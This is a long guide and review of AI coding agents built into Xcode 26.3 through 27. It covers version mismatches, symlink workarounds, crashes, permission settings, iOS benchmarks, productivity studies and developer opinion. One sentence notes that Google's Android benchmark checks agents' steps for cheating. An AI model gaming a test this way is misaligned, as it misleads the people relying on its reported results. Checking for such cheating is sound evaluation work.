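Xcode keeps its own copy of each agent, so updating Codex or Claude Code in Terminal doesn't update the one in Xcode. The version installed in Xcode is listed in Xcode > Settings > Components, under Other Components. Running `codex --version` or `claude --version` in Terminal shows the Terminal copy's version.

| Agent and date | Copy in Xcode | Newer version | Effect |
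|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, February 2026 | Limited to gpt-5.2-codex | 0.98.0, with gpt-5.3-codex | Newer model unavailable |
| Claude Agent, April 2026 | 2.1.59 | 2.1.92 | Apparent login fix missing |
| Gemini CLI, summer 2026 | 0.42.0 | Not given | Gemini 3.5 Flash unavailable |
| Codex, November 2026 | 0.140.0 | 0.166.0 | Every request failed |

The February delay in Tsai's log was fairly mild. Codex still worked in the first release candidate of Xcode 26.3, and the second, 17 days later, added the newer model. A model available in Terminal but missing from Xcode's menu is a sign of this kind of delay.

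In November, the old agent stopped working altogether. In Xcode 26.6, it rejected GPT-5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol as unsupported, although the newer Codex in Terminal answered a test prompt using GPT-6.1 Sol and the same ChatGPT Pro account.

That test shows that the account could use GPT-6.1 Sol. The old version of Codex is the most likely cause, but the test doesn't prove it, because the copy in Terminal also had its own login and settings. Users had reported Codex 0.140.0 in the Xcode 27 betas by July, so that version was at least three months old. Reinstalling the component didn't help, and the report doesn't give the version installed afterward. The developer could have continued in Terminal, using mcpbridge to reach Xcode's tools.

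An outdated default setting can cause similar errors. According to a developer in *Codex integration just stopped working*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.3 Codex from ChatGPT plans in June, but Xcode's Codex settings apparently still used it by default. Choosing another model by name and starting a new conversation should fix this.

Xcode itself can also be too old. Apple announced that Codex would stop working in Xcode 26.3 on 8 May 2026 and told developers to upgrade to 26.4 or later. When one user in *R.I.P. Codex in Xcode* asked ChatGPT inside Xcode about the message "Codex is no longer available", it wrongly replied that Apple had replaced Codex with its own AI models. A chat model may not know about a recent change in Xcode, so Apple's notices are a better place to look.

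### Replacing Xcode's copy with a link

Some developers replace Xcode's copy of an agent with a symbolic link to the one they use in Terminal. Xcode then starts the newer program. Swift with Majid gives this command for Claude in Xcode 26.3:

`ln -sf $(which claude) ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3/claude`

Here, `which claude` finds the newer program, and `-f` removes an existing file without asking. It's safer to rename Xcode's copy first and leave out the `-f`, so the original is easy to restore:

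```text
cd ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3
mv claude claude-original
ln -s "$(which claude)" claude
```

The main risk is that the newer agent is incompatible with Xcode. On OpenAI's forum, a developer with Xcode 26.5 installed three versions of Codex by hand to get around the sign-in fault. Versions 0.133.0 and 0.139.0 failed, and only the older 0.120.0 worked, but without GPT-5.5. If Xcode uses a link to the agent in Terminal, updating that agent also changes the one in Xcode and can break it, even when Xcode itself hasn't changed.

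The command is specific to Xcode 26.3 because later versions use different folders. A linked program won't match the checksum that Xcode stores for the agent, and correcting the checksum only helps until the next update changes the program. An Xcode update may also replace the link. In Xcode 26.6 or later, adding the newer agent over ACP avoids changing Xcode's files, but it may not work. One developer got Codex working this way in the 26.6 release candidate, while the developer with the November fault got a communication error.

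### Agents that ignore Xcode's tools or miss a file

Gui Rambo has complained that agents in Xcode 26.3 use terminal commands to read files. When this happens, the conversation shows commands such as `cat`, `ls` or `xcodebuild` where the agent could have used `XcodeRead`, `XcodeLS` or `BuildProject`. Unexpected requests for permission are another sign. A reminder to use Xcode's tools, either in the prompt or in the project's instruction file, usually fixes this.

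When an agent runs terminal commands instead of using Xcode's tools, missing instructions may not be the cause. *Xcode 27 Beta 1* quotes Xcode's instructions to Gemini, which already tell it to avoid `ls` and `find` for basic information about a project. Some terminal commands are also reasonable, such as `git` to look at earlier versions. If the agent tries Xcode's tools and they fail, the developer should check the list of allowed tools.

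According to iClarified (2026), Apple warned in its notes for the second release candidate of Xcode 26.3 that a file pasted into the coding assistant might not reach the agent. Users can check by asking the agent to quote the file's last line before it starts work. If it can't, they can paste the text itself, or add the file to the project and select it with `@`. In the same notes, Apple warned that some agent settings don't take effect until Xcode is restarted.

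The `@` menu can also fail. A developer reported that it stopped working in Xcode 26 and 27 when a project had many Swift packages, and that removing some fixed it. The developer made a sample project that reproduces the fault but hadn't found out how many packages trigger it. Typing the file's path into the prompt is a less drastic workaround.

An agent can also check the wrong preview. Releasebot's *Xcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Apple's notes for the 27.3 beta, which list a fix for a bug where `RenderPreview` could return a different preview from the one requested. In earlier versions, the developer should look at the returned image before accepting the agent's claim that the screen is right.

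In Xcode 26.4, agents sometimes announced a first step and then did nothing, though sending another message could restart the work. One developer restarted Xcode and found that text missing from the conversation had appeared, so a silent agent may have done more than it showed. Another developer, who had switched from OpenAI to Claude, saw a prompt to install Codex "to resume the conversation". That wording suggests Xcode was trying to reopen an old conversation, so starting a new one with Claude Agent is worth trying before installing Codex.

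### Freezes, lost prompts and crashes

Christian Tietze reported in February that Xcode 26.3 could freeze with two alerts blocking each other if a file changed on disk while he was typing in it. Agents make this more likely because they edit files while the developer works. Saving before running the agent and not typing in the files it is editing should prevent the freeze. If Xcode has already frozen, the developer can force it to quit, then compare the file with the last commit, because either set of edits may be incomplete.

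Apple confirmed a different freeze, in which Xcode could hang indefinitely when an agent asked a question. The bug probably affected 26.5, the first version in which agents could ask clarifying questions, and Apple fixed it in 26.6. That update also fixed a crash that happened when a developer closed a window while an agent was working.

In the Xcode 27 beta, a known issue could cause Xcode to start a second response on top of the first if the developer clicked Yes or No under "Implement the plan?" while the agent was still writing. Apple advised waiting for the agent to finish.

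A developer using Xcode 26.3 lost a long prompt after picking Codex from the menu at the top, expecting to change the agent. The menu started a new conversation instead and erased the text. A crash could also erase an unfinished prompt, and the developer had noticed crashes when switching apps or taking a screenshot. It's best to choose the agent first and write long prompts in a text file.

The permission crash in Xcode 27 can waste tokens as well as lose text. A developer running version 27.0 on macOS 26.7 reported that, after less than a day of normal use, Xcode crashed every time Claude Agent needed permission for a terminal command. Each restart used a lot of tokens, presumably because the agent had to read the project again. The thread had 16 replies by November, so others may have had the same problem. Apple's notes for the 27.2 and 27.3 betas don't list a fix.

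Until there is a fix, the best approach is to prevent the permission prompt from appearing. The developer can tell the agent to use only Xcode's tools and, if necessary, allow a harmless command such as `ls` in the settings beforehand. Allowing every command would also prevent the prompts but would remove a useful protection. If the crashes continue, the developer can run the agent in Terminal, where it asks for permission outside Xcode.

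### Finding out where the fault is

These checks start with the quickest:

1. **Test the agent.** Start a new conversation and send "Reply with exactly OK." If that works, the login and the model are fine, so skip to step 6.
2. **Test another model in Xcode.** If models from two companies fail, suspect the network or Xcode.
3. **Test the same agent in Terminal.** Use the same account and model. If it fails there too, the cause is probably the account, the provider or the model, so check the usage limit and the provider's status page. If it works, suspect Xcode's copy of the agent or its login.
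4. **Change the model in Xcode.** If another one works, the fault is in the model setting or the account's access to that model.
5. **Compare the agent's two versions.** Update the agent under Components, then Xcode. If the agent still fails, sign out and in again. An API key that works where the subscription login doesn't points to a login fault.
6. **Try a similar task in a small new project.** If it succeeds, look for a cause in the original project, such as a protected folder or a large number of packages. If it fails, check the agent's permissions.

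For step 3, these commands test Codex and Claude Code. The model names are examples and should match the ones selected in Xcode:

```text
codex exec --skip-git-repo-check --model gpt-6.1-sol "Reply with exactly OK."
claude -p "Reply with exactly OK." --model opus
```

If none of this helps, the Bug button at the bottom of the conversation sends a report to Apple. An Apple engineer said the company could investigate slow agents only from conversations attached this way. The conversation can contain source code, so it's worth reading before sending.

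## How well agents build apps for Apple platforms

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the agents inside Xcode, so the evidence for how good they are is indirect. The closest thing to a fair test is a benchmark from early 2026 that used real tasks from a large iOS app, but it scored the agents' work without running the app, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Individual developers have tried agents on their own projects, but they chose the tasks and judged the results themselves. Two large field studies measured developers' software output with AI, but neither tested Xcode's agents. App Store counts are the weakest evidence because they don't show which tools people used.

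### Developers' own trials

The SameGame conversion is one of the few trials where the Xcode version is known and the model can be inferred. Steve Troughton-Smith described it on 5 February 2026, when only the first release candidate of Xcode 26.3 was available. Codex in that version was limited to gpt-5.2-codex, so he almost certainly used that model.

Codex converted the code from Objective-C to Swift with a single prompt, cutting it from 5,400 lines to 2,900, according to a post that Tsai quotes. Codex also replaced the deprecated functions, but Troughton-Smith had to update a few old project settings, including the minimum system version and the Swift version.

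The lower line count means little by itself. Objective-C normally splits each class between two files and Swift doesn't, so almost any conversion would be shorter. Conversion also suits agents well, because the old code specifies what the new code has to do.

Building a new app involves more guesswork. *Why personal iPhone apps are finally worth building* describes a small app called One Move, which its developer built with an agent in a recorded two-hour session after an hour of preparation. The developer used seven prompts and wrote no Swift by hand. The only manual step was selecting a developer team in Xcode, which determines whose identity is used to sign the app. The developer used the app the next morning and was satisfied, but warned against applying these numbers to every iOS project.

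Another developer, samfoy, built a native app in three days without being able to write Swift. According to *I built a native iOS app in three days*, the agent wrote 566 tests, but they mostly covered what happens when everything goes well, and the real checking was tapping around on a phone. One mistake samfoy learned to spot was code that opened a new network connection every time a screen appeared. An app with that fault can build, pass its tests and look right in a preview.

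Blake Crosley has longer experience, with eight apps in the App Store and 293 Swift files. In June 2026, Crosley wrote that agents excel at SwiftUI views, data models, refactoring and diagnosing build errors, but fail at editing the project file, signing code and debugging visual problems. This fits the other trials, in which Troughton-Smith had to change project settings and the developer of One Move had to choose a signing team.

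Xcode 27 may have reduced two of these weaknesses, since agents now have tools for build settings and can operate the simulator. Signing will probably remain partly manual because it depends on the developer's Apple account.

These trials show that an agent can build a small working app, but not how often it succeeds. Developers whose projects fail early are less likely to publish details such as the number of prompts they used. Some developers did report failures, and the most specific reports involve SwiftUI.

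### Are agents better at UIKit than SwiftUI?

UIKit is Apple's older framework for building iPhone interfaces, and SwiftUI is the newer one. A UIKit developer writes the steps that create and update each label or button, while a SwiftUI developer describes what the screen should contain for any given data, and the framework updates the screen when the data changes.

On 9 February 2026, Troughton-Smith wrote that Codex in Xcode was "way better" at creating great UIKit or AppKit apps than great SwiftUI ones. Gui Rambo reported that all of his attempts to have language models create SwiftUI apps had ended in frustration, but that he was getting "very interesting results" after a couple of days with a UIKit app.

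Troughton-Smith was probably still using gpt-5.2-codex in the first release candidate. Rambo was describing language models in general, so his complaint can't be tied to one model or to Xcode 26.3. Neither developer gave figures in these posts, and Rambo's comparison involved different apps.

Troughton-Smith thought the likely cause was that models have much more UIKit code to learn from, which is plausible because UIKit is 11 years older. *Apple LLM Generating SwiftUI* (Tsai, 2025) quotes research from Apple, which found that interface code makes up less than one percent of the examples in some curated training sets. This helps explain why models struggle with interfaces, but the figure covers all interface code, so it doesn't explain why SwiftUI would be harder than UIKit.

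Rambo blamed the syntax, and had seen many models misplace opening and closing braces in complex SwiftUI code. This simplified row from a weather forecast shows how that can happen:

```swift
VStack {
    ForEach(days) { day in
        HStack {
            Text(day.name)
            Text(day.temperature)
        }
    }
}
```

`HStack` puts the day and the temperature side by side. If the model puts the closing brace of `HStack` one line too early, the code still compiles, but the temperature appears below the day. A missing brace is less serious for an agent that builds the project, because the compiler will report it, but the agent needs a preview to notice a misplaced one.

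Before Xcode 26.3 came out, the developer Jacob Bartlett, whom Tsai also quotes, argued that models are unlikely to get the newest SwiftUI functions right on the first attempt, because they have seen "mountains" of UIKit code but little that uses those functions. He also argued that agents remove one of UIKit's main drawbacks, the repetitive code it requires. The point about new functions seems sound, but it applies to recent additions to UIKit too. Xcode's documentation search and guides should help with both.

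Rambo also found that models put too much of the app's logic in SwiftUI's interface code, which didn't happen with UIKit. This may matter more in the long run than his other complaint, because such an app can work perfectly and still be hard to test or change. A rule in the project's instruction file may help, such as the earlier example that keeps network code out of the views.

Other reports from 2026 are more favorable about agents' work in SwiftUI. Crosley lists SwiftUI views among the things agents do best. The programmer Simon Willison had an AI model write SwiftUI apps to monitor a Mac's performance and was "very happy with the results". The difference may come partly from newer models and partly from different standards, since Willison wanted tools for his own laptop and Troughton-Smith was asking whether the apps were great.

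In June, Apple added SwiftUI skills to Xcode 27 that address some of these complaints. According to *Xcode 27 ships with Apple-native agent skills*, `swiftui-specialist` covers SwiftUI code structure and data flow, and `swiftui-whats-new-27` covers the latest functions. The announcement included no measurements to support its promise of "modern, idiomatic, and performant" code. UIKit also got a skill, so any gap between the two frameworks could remain even if both improved.

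The claim was credible for Codex in February, but it's a weak reason to choose UIKit for a new app now. An undecided developer can have the agent build one typical screen in each framework and compare the code.

### A benchmark with a real iOS app

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study most relevant to iOS, used 50 tasks from the iOS app of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The app has about 500,000 lines of Swift and Objective-C. For each task, the agent received a written description of the feature, averaging 450 words, and usually a visual design. It had to return a patch, a file listing its changes to the code.

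One of the easier tasks was to raise the limit on how many custom emoji a user can save from 300 to 999. The agent also had to update the warning messages, let the company's server control the limit later, and apply the change everywhere people save emoji.

Tian and colleagues tested 22 combinations of agent and model, and the best three solved only 6 of the 50 tasks. The table shows a selection. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes all the task's tests, about nine on average.

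| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Individual tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 50 | 26.7% |
| Codex | GLM-4.6 | 6 of 50 | 19.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 5 of 50 | 21.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 50 | 24.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 of 50 | 21.8% |
| OpenCode | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 of 50 | 12.0% |
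| Codex | GPT-5.1 | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |

These scores are low, but the scoring method makes them hard to interpret. The tests search the text of the patch for signs of the required changes and never compile or run the app. They could pass a patch with a misspelled variable or fail a correct solution written in an unexpected way, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than 12 percent.

Fifty tasks is also a small sample. If they were a random selection of such work, a score of 6 out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 24 percent. Opus 4.5 solved six tasks in Cursor and one in OpenCode, which the paper emphasizes as a sixfold difference. In three runs with Claude Code, the same model solved three, four and three tasks, so a difference of one task between two agents is not evidence that one is better.

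The most common failure, at 54 percent, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on a new feature for only some users. Large companies use these flags routinely, but a developer working alone may not need any, so the benchmark is stricter than many ordinary app projects. A company that needs flags can require them in its instruction file.

Other developers will probably find the effect of task size more useful. Agents solved 18 percent of tasks that required changes to one or two files, but only 2 percent of those that required seven or more. This supports the earlier advice to give agents smaller tasks, although larger tasks offer more chances to fail a test.

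A longer prompt didn't necessarily help. Tian and colleagues tried 12 prompts with Claude Code and GLM-4.6. A prompt about handling missing data, slow networks and other difficult cases raised the share of tests passed from 19.3 to 26.7 percent, but the agent solved no more tasks than with the basic prompt. With the most elaborate prompts, it solved two tasks instead of five. This is only weak evidence against detailed prompts, because the elaborate ones added general advice on how to work, while the strong prompt for the temperature picker specified the feature itself.

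### How far the benchmark results have aged

*SWE-Bench Mobile* didn't test the agents inside Xcode, and its Codex results don't include gpt-5.2-codex, the model Xcode 26.3 started with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

Results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from public projects, give an idea of how much models have improved. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 percent of the tasks in results that Willison discussed in February. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97 percent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

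A current model would very likely solve more of the Xiaohongshu iOS tasks too, but it's not possible to predict how many from the Python scores. Opus 4.5 did well on the Python tasks but solved at most 6 of the 50 iOS tasks. The Python tasks are mostly bug fixes in public code, while the iOS tasks are new features in a private app with its own conventions.

An older benchmark, *SwiftEval*, gives another reason not to rely on Python scores. Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova (2025) argue that the Swift problems in other benchmarks are often poor machine translations from Python, and that some are impossible to solve in Swift. The researchers, who work at the Mac software company MacPaw, wrote 28 problems by hand and used them to test 44 models. They gave each model 20 attempts per problem and checked the answers with unit tests.

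GPT-4o scored 88.9 percent in Swift and 90.3 percent in Python, according to MacPaw's *SwiftEval* results page. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct, which is small enough to run on many Macs, scored 88.4 percent in Python but only 40 percent in Swift. These models are now out of date, and they were not working as agents that could build and correct their code. Even so, a small local model's Python score may greatly overstate how well it writes Swift.

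The Chinese company MiniMax has a benchmark called VIBE, with a separate set of native iOS projects. MiniMax's *Why We Built VIBE Bench* explains that another AI agent acts as the judge. LLM Stats' *VIBE iOS* lists a score of 88 percent for MiniMax M2.1, one of the private models that a developer connected to Claude Agent in Xcode 26.3. The newer MiniMax M3 scored 50.1 percent on a successor benchmark that combines web, Android and iOS projects, according to LLM Stats' *VIBE-V2*.

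The lower score doesn't mean that M3 is worse, because the two tests contain different projects. The scores are also of little use for judging Claude Agent or Codex. MiniMax designed the tests, and each leaderboard contains only one of its own models.

Few benchmarks check whether a generated mobile app works when someone uses it. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) compares four that cover mobile interfaces. They work with mockups, design files, critiques or screenshots, and none directly verifies how a native app runs. Google describes a more thorough Android benchmark on the Android Developers site. It includes building features for a private app and checks the agents' steps for cheating. A similar test for Xcode would be much better evidence than anything available now.

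### Two studies of developers at work

The field studies are much larger, but they measure how much developers produce, not how well an agent builds an app. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for output to double. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code on Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go code, so the study didn't cover Xcode's agents or Swift.

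The researchers measured output by counting pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes to add to a project. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase was company-wide and may have had causes other than AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by 46 percent. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

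Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause. If the same applies to Apple development, a developer with a ten-year-old app can expect less help than someone starting a new one.

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring about quality, although this measure misses faults that nobody noticed or that were fixed another way. The number of reversals still rose because there were about three times as many pull requests. Human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and fewer of those reviews contained a written comment.

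In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code reaches users, by studying more than 100,000 GitHub developers who used Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. They didn't test Xcode's agents either. Using every kind of AI tool in the study, from code completion to agents that work alone, raised commits by 180 percent but releases, or published versions, by only 30 percent.

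Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. App developers still have similar work to do, including testing on real devices and getting through App Store review. An agent that writes a feature in ten minutes may therefore speed up the next release by much less than the coding time it saves.

The studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. In the GitHub data, the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which Demirer and colleagues attribute more to better models than to practice. A study by He and colleagues found that output grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users gained no more than colleagues working without AI after any of three model releases. The comparison around model releases was weak because only 36 developers were still working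 without AI by the last one.

If better models explain most of the growth, the February trials probably understate what today's agents can do. If practice matters more, someone who installs Claude Agent this week shouldn't expect Troughton-Smith's results right away. Both explanations could be partly true.

### New apps in the App Store

The App Store has received far more new apps since agents became common. These estimates come from the research firm Sensor Tower:

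| Period | New apps | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nearly 600,000 | Up 30% |
| December 2025 | Not given | Up 60% |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | Up 84% |
| January to June 2026 | About 560,000 | Doubled |

Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026) reports the figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The December figure is from The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, and the half-year total is from TechSpot (2026). A second firm, Appfigures, found a similar trend and estimated that new iOS apps rose by 80 percent in the first quarter, according to Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026).

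Apple said at its June conference that developers were submitting over 1,000 apps an hour, according to Burkhardt (2026) in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*. At that rate, Apple would receive more than four million submissions in six months, nearly eight times Sensor Tower's count of new apps. Apple's figure presumably includes updates, repeated submissions and rejected apps.

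None of these figures isolates the effect of Xcode 26.3. The growth started in 2025, and Apple didn't release 26.3 to the general public until 26 February 2026, nearly two thirds of the way through the first quarter. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) notes that the surge at the end of 2025 coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers could already use that model through Claude Code or Cursor.

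Growth accelerated after February. Sensor Tower's figures imply about 324,000 new apps in the second quarter, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Xcode 26.3 may have contributed, but better models and greater use of other agents may have too. The number of new apps can also change a lot without coding agents. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) puts it at over a million in 2016, long before such agents existed, and at less than half that in 2018.

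Although there are more apps, total App Store downloads rose by only 2 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026). That total includes established apps, so it is weak evidence of how often people download the new ones.

Demirer and colleagues found that the combined use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The data don't show whether the apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. An app that someone builds for personal use, like One Move, can also succeed without any downloads.

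## What developers welcomed and what they objected to

Most developers who wrote about Xcode 26.3 in February 2026 liked having agents in Xcode. Apart from the complaints about SwiftUI code, they objected mostly to Apple's priorities and the companies behind the models.

The people quoted here aren't a representative sample. Many of them write blogs or post on Mastodon, and people usually visit Apple's forum because something has gone wrong.

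The closest thing to a proper survey of Apple-platform developers is *visionOS Professionals Survey 2026* (Krikorian and Weidlich, 2026), which covers only a small part of the field: 123 people who work on apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. In May, 106 of them used AI coding tools and only 9 used no AI at all. Krikorian and Weidlich recruited through online communities and warn that this favors engaged members. They also grouped Claude Code, Codex and Xcode's own AI into one answer option, and didn't ask whether people liked the tools they used.

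According to Amplifying's *Swift Coding Agents*, 42.6 percent of pull requests in public Swift projects on GitHub showed signs of agent use in October. The share of developers who use agents may be different, since those who do probably open more pull requests. The count also misses agents that leave no public trace.

### An easier start and a more open Apple

Jordan Morgan already used agents in Terminal but still enjoyed using them in Xcode, partly because he could easily select and delete a whole prompt, which he found awkward in Terminal. He also preferred Xcode's native look to that of OpenAI's Codex app. He wrote on Swiftjective-C that Xcode was "a wonderful place to start" for anyone late to Claude Code or Codex.

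John Voorhees had been building apps mostly from Terminal, which he said "works but isn't ideal". In MacStories' *Apple’s Xcode 26.3 Release Candidate Adds Agentic Coding Tools for Developers*, he wrote that clicking a code snippet in the agent's transcript opens the file at the changed code. He put Xcode at the top of his list of tools to try, but he had only watched a short demonstration.

*Prise en main de Xcode 27* (Furno, 2026) presents Xcode 27 as Apple's response to vibe coding, or building software by describing it in ordinary language, which has attracted many inexperienced people. At Apple's question session in June, Tammy Santana complained that a beginner can end up with working code but be unable to debug, maintain or extend it. She wanted Xcode to offer an explanation after every task. Apple's engineers replied that a line in `AGENTS.md` can request one. That should work, but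 the beginners who most need the explanation are the least likely to know about the file.

Apple's adoption of MCP surprised people more than the agents did. Rui Carmo called it "unusually open for Apple" in a post that Tsai quotes, though he missed having the skills and other conveniences of rival editors. *Issue #122* of the Swift newsletter Fatbobman described the release as a clear signal that Apple would work with mainstream tools, but did not yet place Xcode back in "the first tier".

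The later addition of ACP and plug-ins supports the hopeful reading, although Apple still decides which agents to list and when to update them.

### Documentation written for models

Saagar Jha reacted more sharply to the guides and tools that Apple supplied to agents. In early February, Jha argued that if Apple could have written documentation and improved Xcode all along, developers should notice that it "decided to do it to help AI models instead of you".

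Christian Tietze found the guides useful himself. The one on `InlineArray` lists when to use the type and when to avoid it, a summary he called "painfully absent" from Apple's reference pages. A Swift veteran would normally look for this advice in the original proposal to add the feature to the language. He also came across Visual Intelligence, a framework he hadn't known about. In *Xcode 26 LLM Markdown Summaries Are Actually Useful for Humans*, he says he doesn't mind quick summaries for busy developers.

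His example addresses only part of the complaint. People can read the guides, but Apple had put a better explanation of `InlineArray` in a folder for agents than on the page where a person would look for it. Tietze also suspected that a language model wrote the guides. If so, Apple may not have been holding back documentation for years, although it could easily have published the same summaries for everyone.

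Jha's point about Xcode's tools is weaker, because most of those in 26.3 let an agent do things developers could already do themselves, such as building an app or looking at a preview.

Apple's material for agents was easier to access in Xcode 27. Tsai's *Xcode 27 Announced* quotes Khoa Pham, who thought the new skills were "just as useful" for people who want to read Apple's recommendations and noted that one command exports them. At the June session, an Apple panelist said that the documentation Xcode downloads comes in one version for people and others for models. He didn't say whether the models get the same advice as people, and Jha's complaint depends on that.

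### Copyright in generated code

Paul Haddad mentioned copyright in passing, as something that "for some reason companies seem to ignore", but didn't explain which problem he meant. Nobody else in Tsai's February roundup discussed copyright.

He may have meant that an agent can reproduce code from its training data without the license that came with it. A developer who has never seen the original is unlikely to notice. Ownership is another possible problem. US copyright law requires a human author, so someone who built an app with a few prompts may have a weak claim against a person who copies the code.

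JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that professional developers attributed about 47 percent of their recent work code entirely to agents. JetBrains, which makes rival programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 developers worldwide but gave no figure for Swift.

A record of which code came from an agent would help in either kind of dispute. Claude Code adds a "Co-authored-by" line to its Git commits by default, as Tietze explains in another post, and leaving it in place takes no effort. The line doesn't settle who owns the code, so a company that plans to sell or license its source code should ask a lawyer.

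### Depending on other companies

Apple doesn't make the models behind Xcode's listed agents. Thurrott's *Apple is Bringing Agentic Coding Assistance to Xcode* assumed in February that developers would need a paid Claude or ChatGPT plan, and noted that Apple hadn't mentioned this. The assumption was right for Claude and, in practice, for regular use of Codex.

Paying doesn't guarantee access either, as the ChatGPT Pro subscriber found when Codex failed in November. The developer in Hong Kong, who could use neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, wrote on Apple's forum in August that "Xcode is basically forcing Google users to switch to OpenAI/Anthropic."

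Apple's main response is to offer more choice. Morgan likes the competition and hopes no model ever wins, because the rivalry benefits developers.

Having more companies to choose from doesn't help developers who distrust all of them. At the June session, a developer who didn't want to give Anthropic, OpenAI or Google access asked whether Apple's Foundation Models could run the agent instead. The panel recommended other models that run on the Mac. An engineer had admitted earlier, in answer to a question about local models, that a model running on a MacBook Air can't match one that needs a cluster of powerful processors. He advised giving a local model stricter tests to keep it on track.

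So independence is possible, but it requires giving up some capability or using a lot of hardware. A panelist suggested running the largest models on several Mac Studios working together. That is realistic for a company with confidential code, but much less so for a developer working alone.

### Inside Xcode or in Terminal

Some developers had decided against Xcode's assistant before it had agents. In August 2025, one of them explained in *What Xcode 26's AI Chat Integration Is Missing*, on Tsai's blog, why they had gone back to running Claude Code in Cursor's terminal. The assistant couldn't build the project to check its work, didn't load the developer's coding standards, and wouldn't accept a new message until it had answered the last one.

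Apple has since addressed all three complaints. Agents in Xcode 26.3 could build projects and read instruction files, and Xcode 26.5 added queued messages. Anthropic also says that Claude Agent uses the same harness as Claude Code, so there are fewer differences in what the agent itself can do.

A developer at the June session had used Claude Code in Terminal for so long that they barely needed Xcode, and asked what they were missing. An Apple engineer replied that a terminal is "just a lot of text flying by" in one long sequence. Xcode shows the changes beside the conversation and gives the agent context about what the developer is working on. Another panelist conceded that Terminal is sometimes the right choice.

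Morgan nearly decided against using Xcode's assistant. He considered Apple's MCP tools "the star of the show", and his existing agents could use them without the assistant. Because Apple opened these tools to other agents, developers have less reason to work inside Xcode. Morgan stayed because he expected Apple to keep improving the assistant, but he disliked having another set of skills and servers to maintain.

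Other developers use both Xcode's agent and Claude Code. In *Xcode 26.3 + Claude Agent*, Fatbobman describes switching often between the two, which compile the project in different ways. To avoid maintaining two sets of instructions, Fatbobman uses one `CLAUDE.md` that tells the agent to check the environment variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` to see whether it is running in Xcode or Terminal. The agent then follows the matching instructions.

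A forum post from June, *Really happy with Xcode 27 Beta 1 + Claude Agent results*, is the most direct comparison of Claude Agent in Xcode with Claude Code. The poster had both work on the same app and found the agent in Xcode "far more versed" in SwiftUI, even when Claude Code had extra SwiftUI skills. The agent in Xcode made several complex screens visibly faster. On its first try, it also fixed a Liquid Glass bug that the poster hadn't been able to solve with Claude Code. But it used tokens at a "mind boggling speed".

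Because the harness is the same, the difference probably came from Apple's instructions and tools, or from a different model or effort setting. The heavy token use may be part of the explanation, if the agent read more of the project before changing it. One developer's experience with one app isn't enough to show which of these causes mattered. Claude Code can now load Apple's skills too, so Terminal users could get some of the same benefit.

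No figures seem to exist on how many developers prefer each arrangement. Claude Code made 79 percent of the agent-marked Swift pull requests that Amplifying counted, but the data don't separate work done in Xcode from work done in Terminal. The data also probably undercount Codex, because Amplifying identifies it through records of tasks that ran on OpenAI's servers.

Many Apple developers probably had an agent set up elsewhere before they tried Xcode's. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 39 percent of professional developers used Claude Code at work in May to July 2026, up from 18 percent in January. Codex use rose from 3 to 16 percent. For developers who already have a working setup, Xcode's assistant has to be enough of an improvement to justify maintaining a second one.

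### AI buttons and an editor that needs work

A developer who doesn't use AI posted "Please deslopify Xcode" on Apple's forum in October ("slop" is slang for poor AI output). The developer had found the setting to disable AI but complained that the button and hints were still there. They said Xcode 27 felt like "a dumbed down code slot machine" compared with Xcode 16, and they wanted a stable, fast editor for writing code by hand.

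At the June session, Apple's panel had said that developers can adopt as much or as little of the new workflow as they like. That doesn't help someone who has turned the feature off but still sees its buttons, and asking Apple to remove them in that case seems a modest request.

The writer also dismissed the AI features as toys for people who pretend to make software. In a JetBrains survey, however, about a quarter of senior developers said that agents generate more than 80 percent of their code, a larger share than among juniors. The writer isn't the only holdout, though, since JetBrains classed 23 percent of developers as people who still write most of their code by hand.

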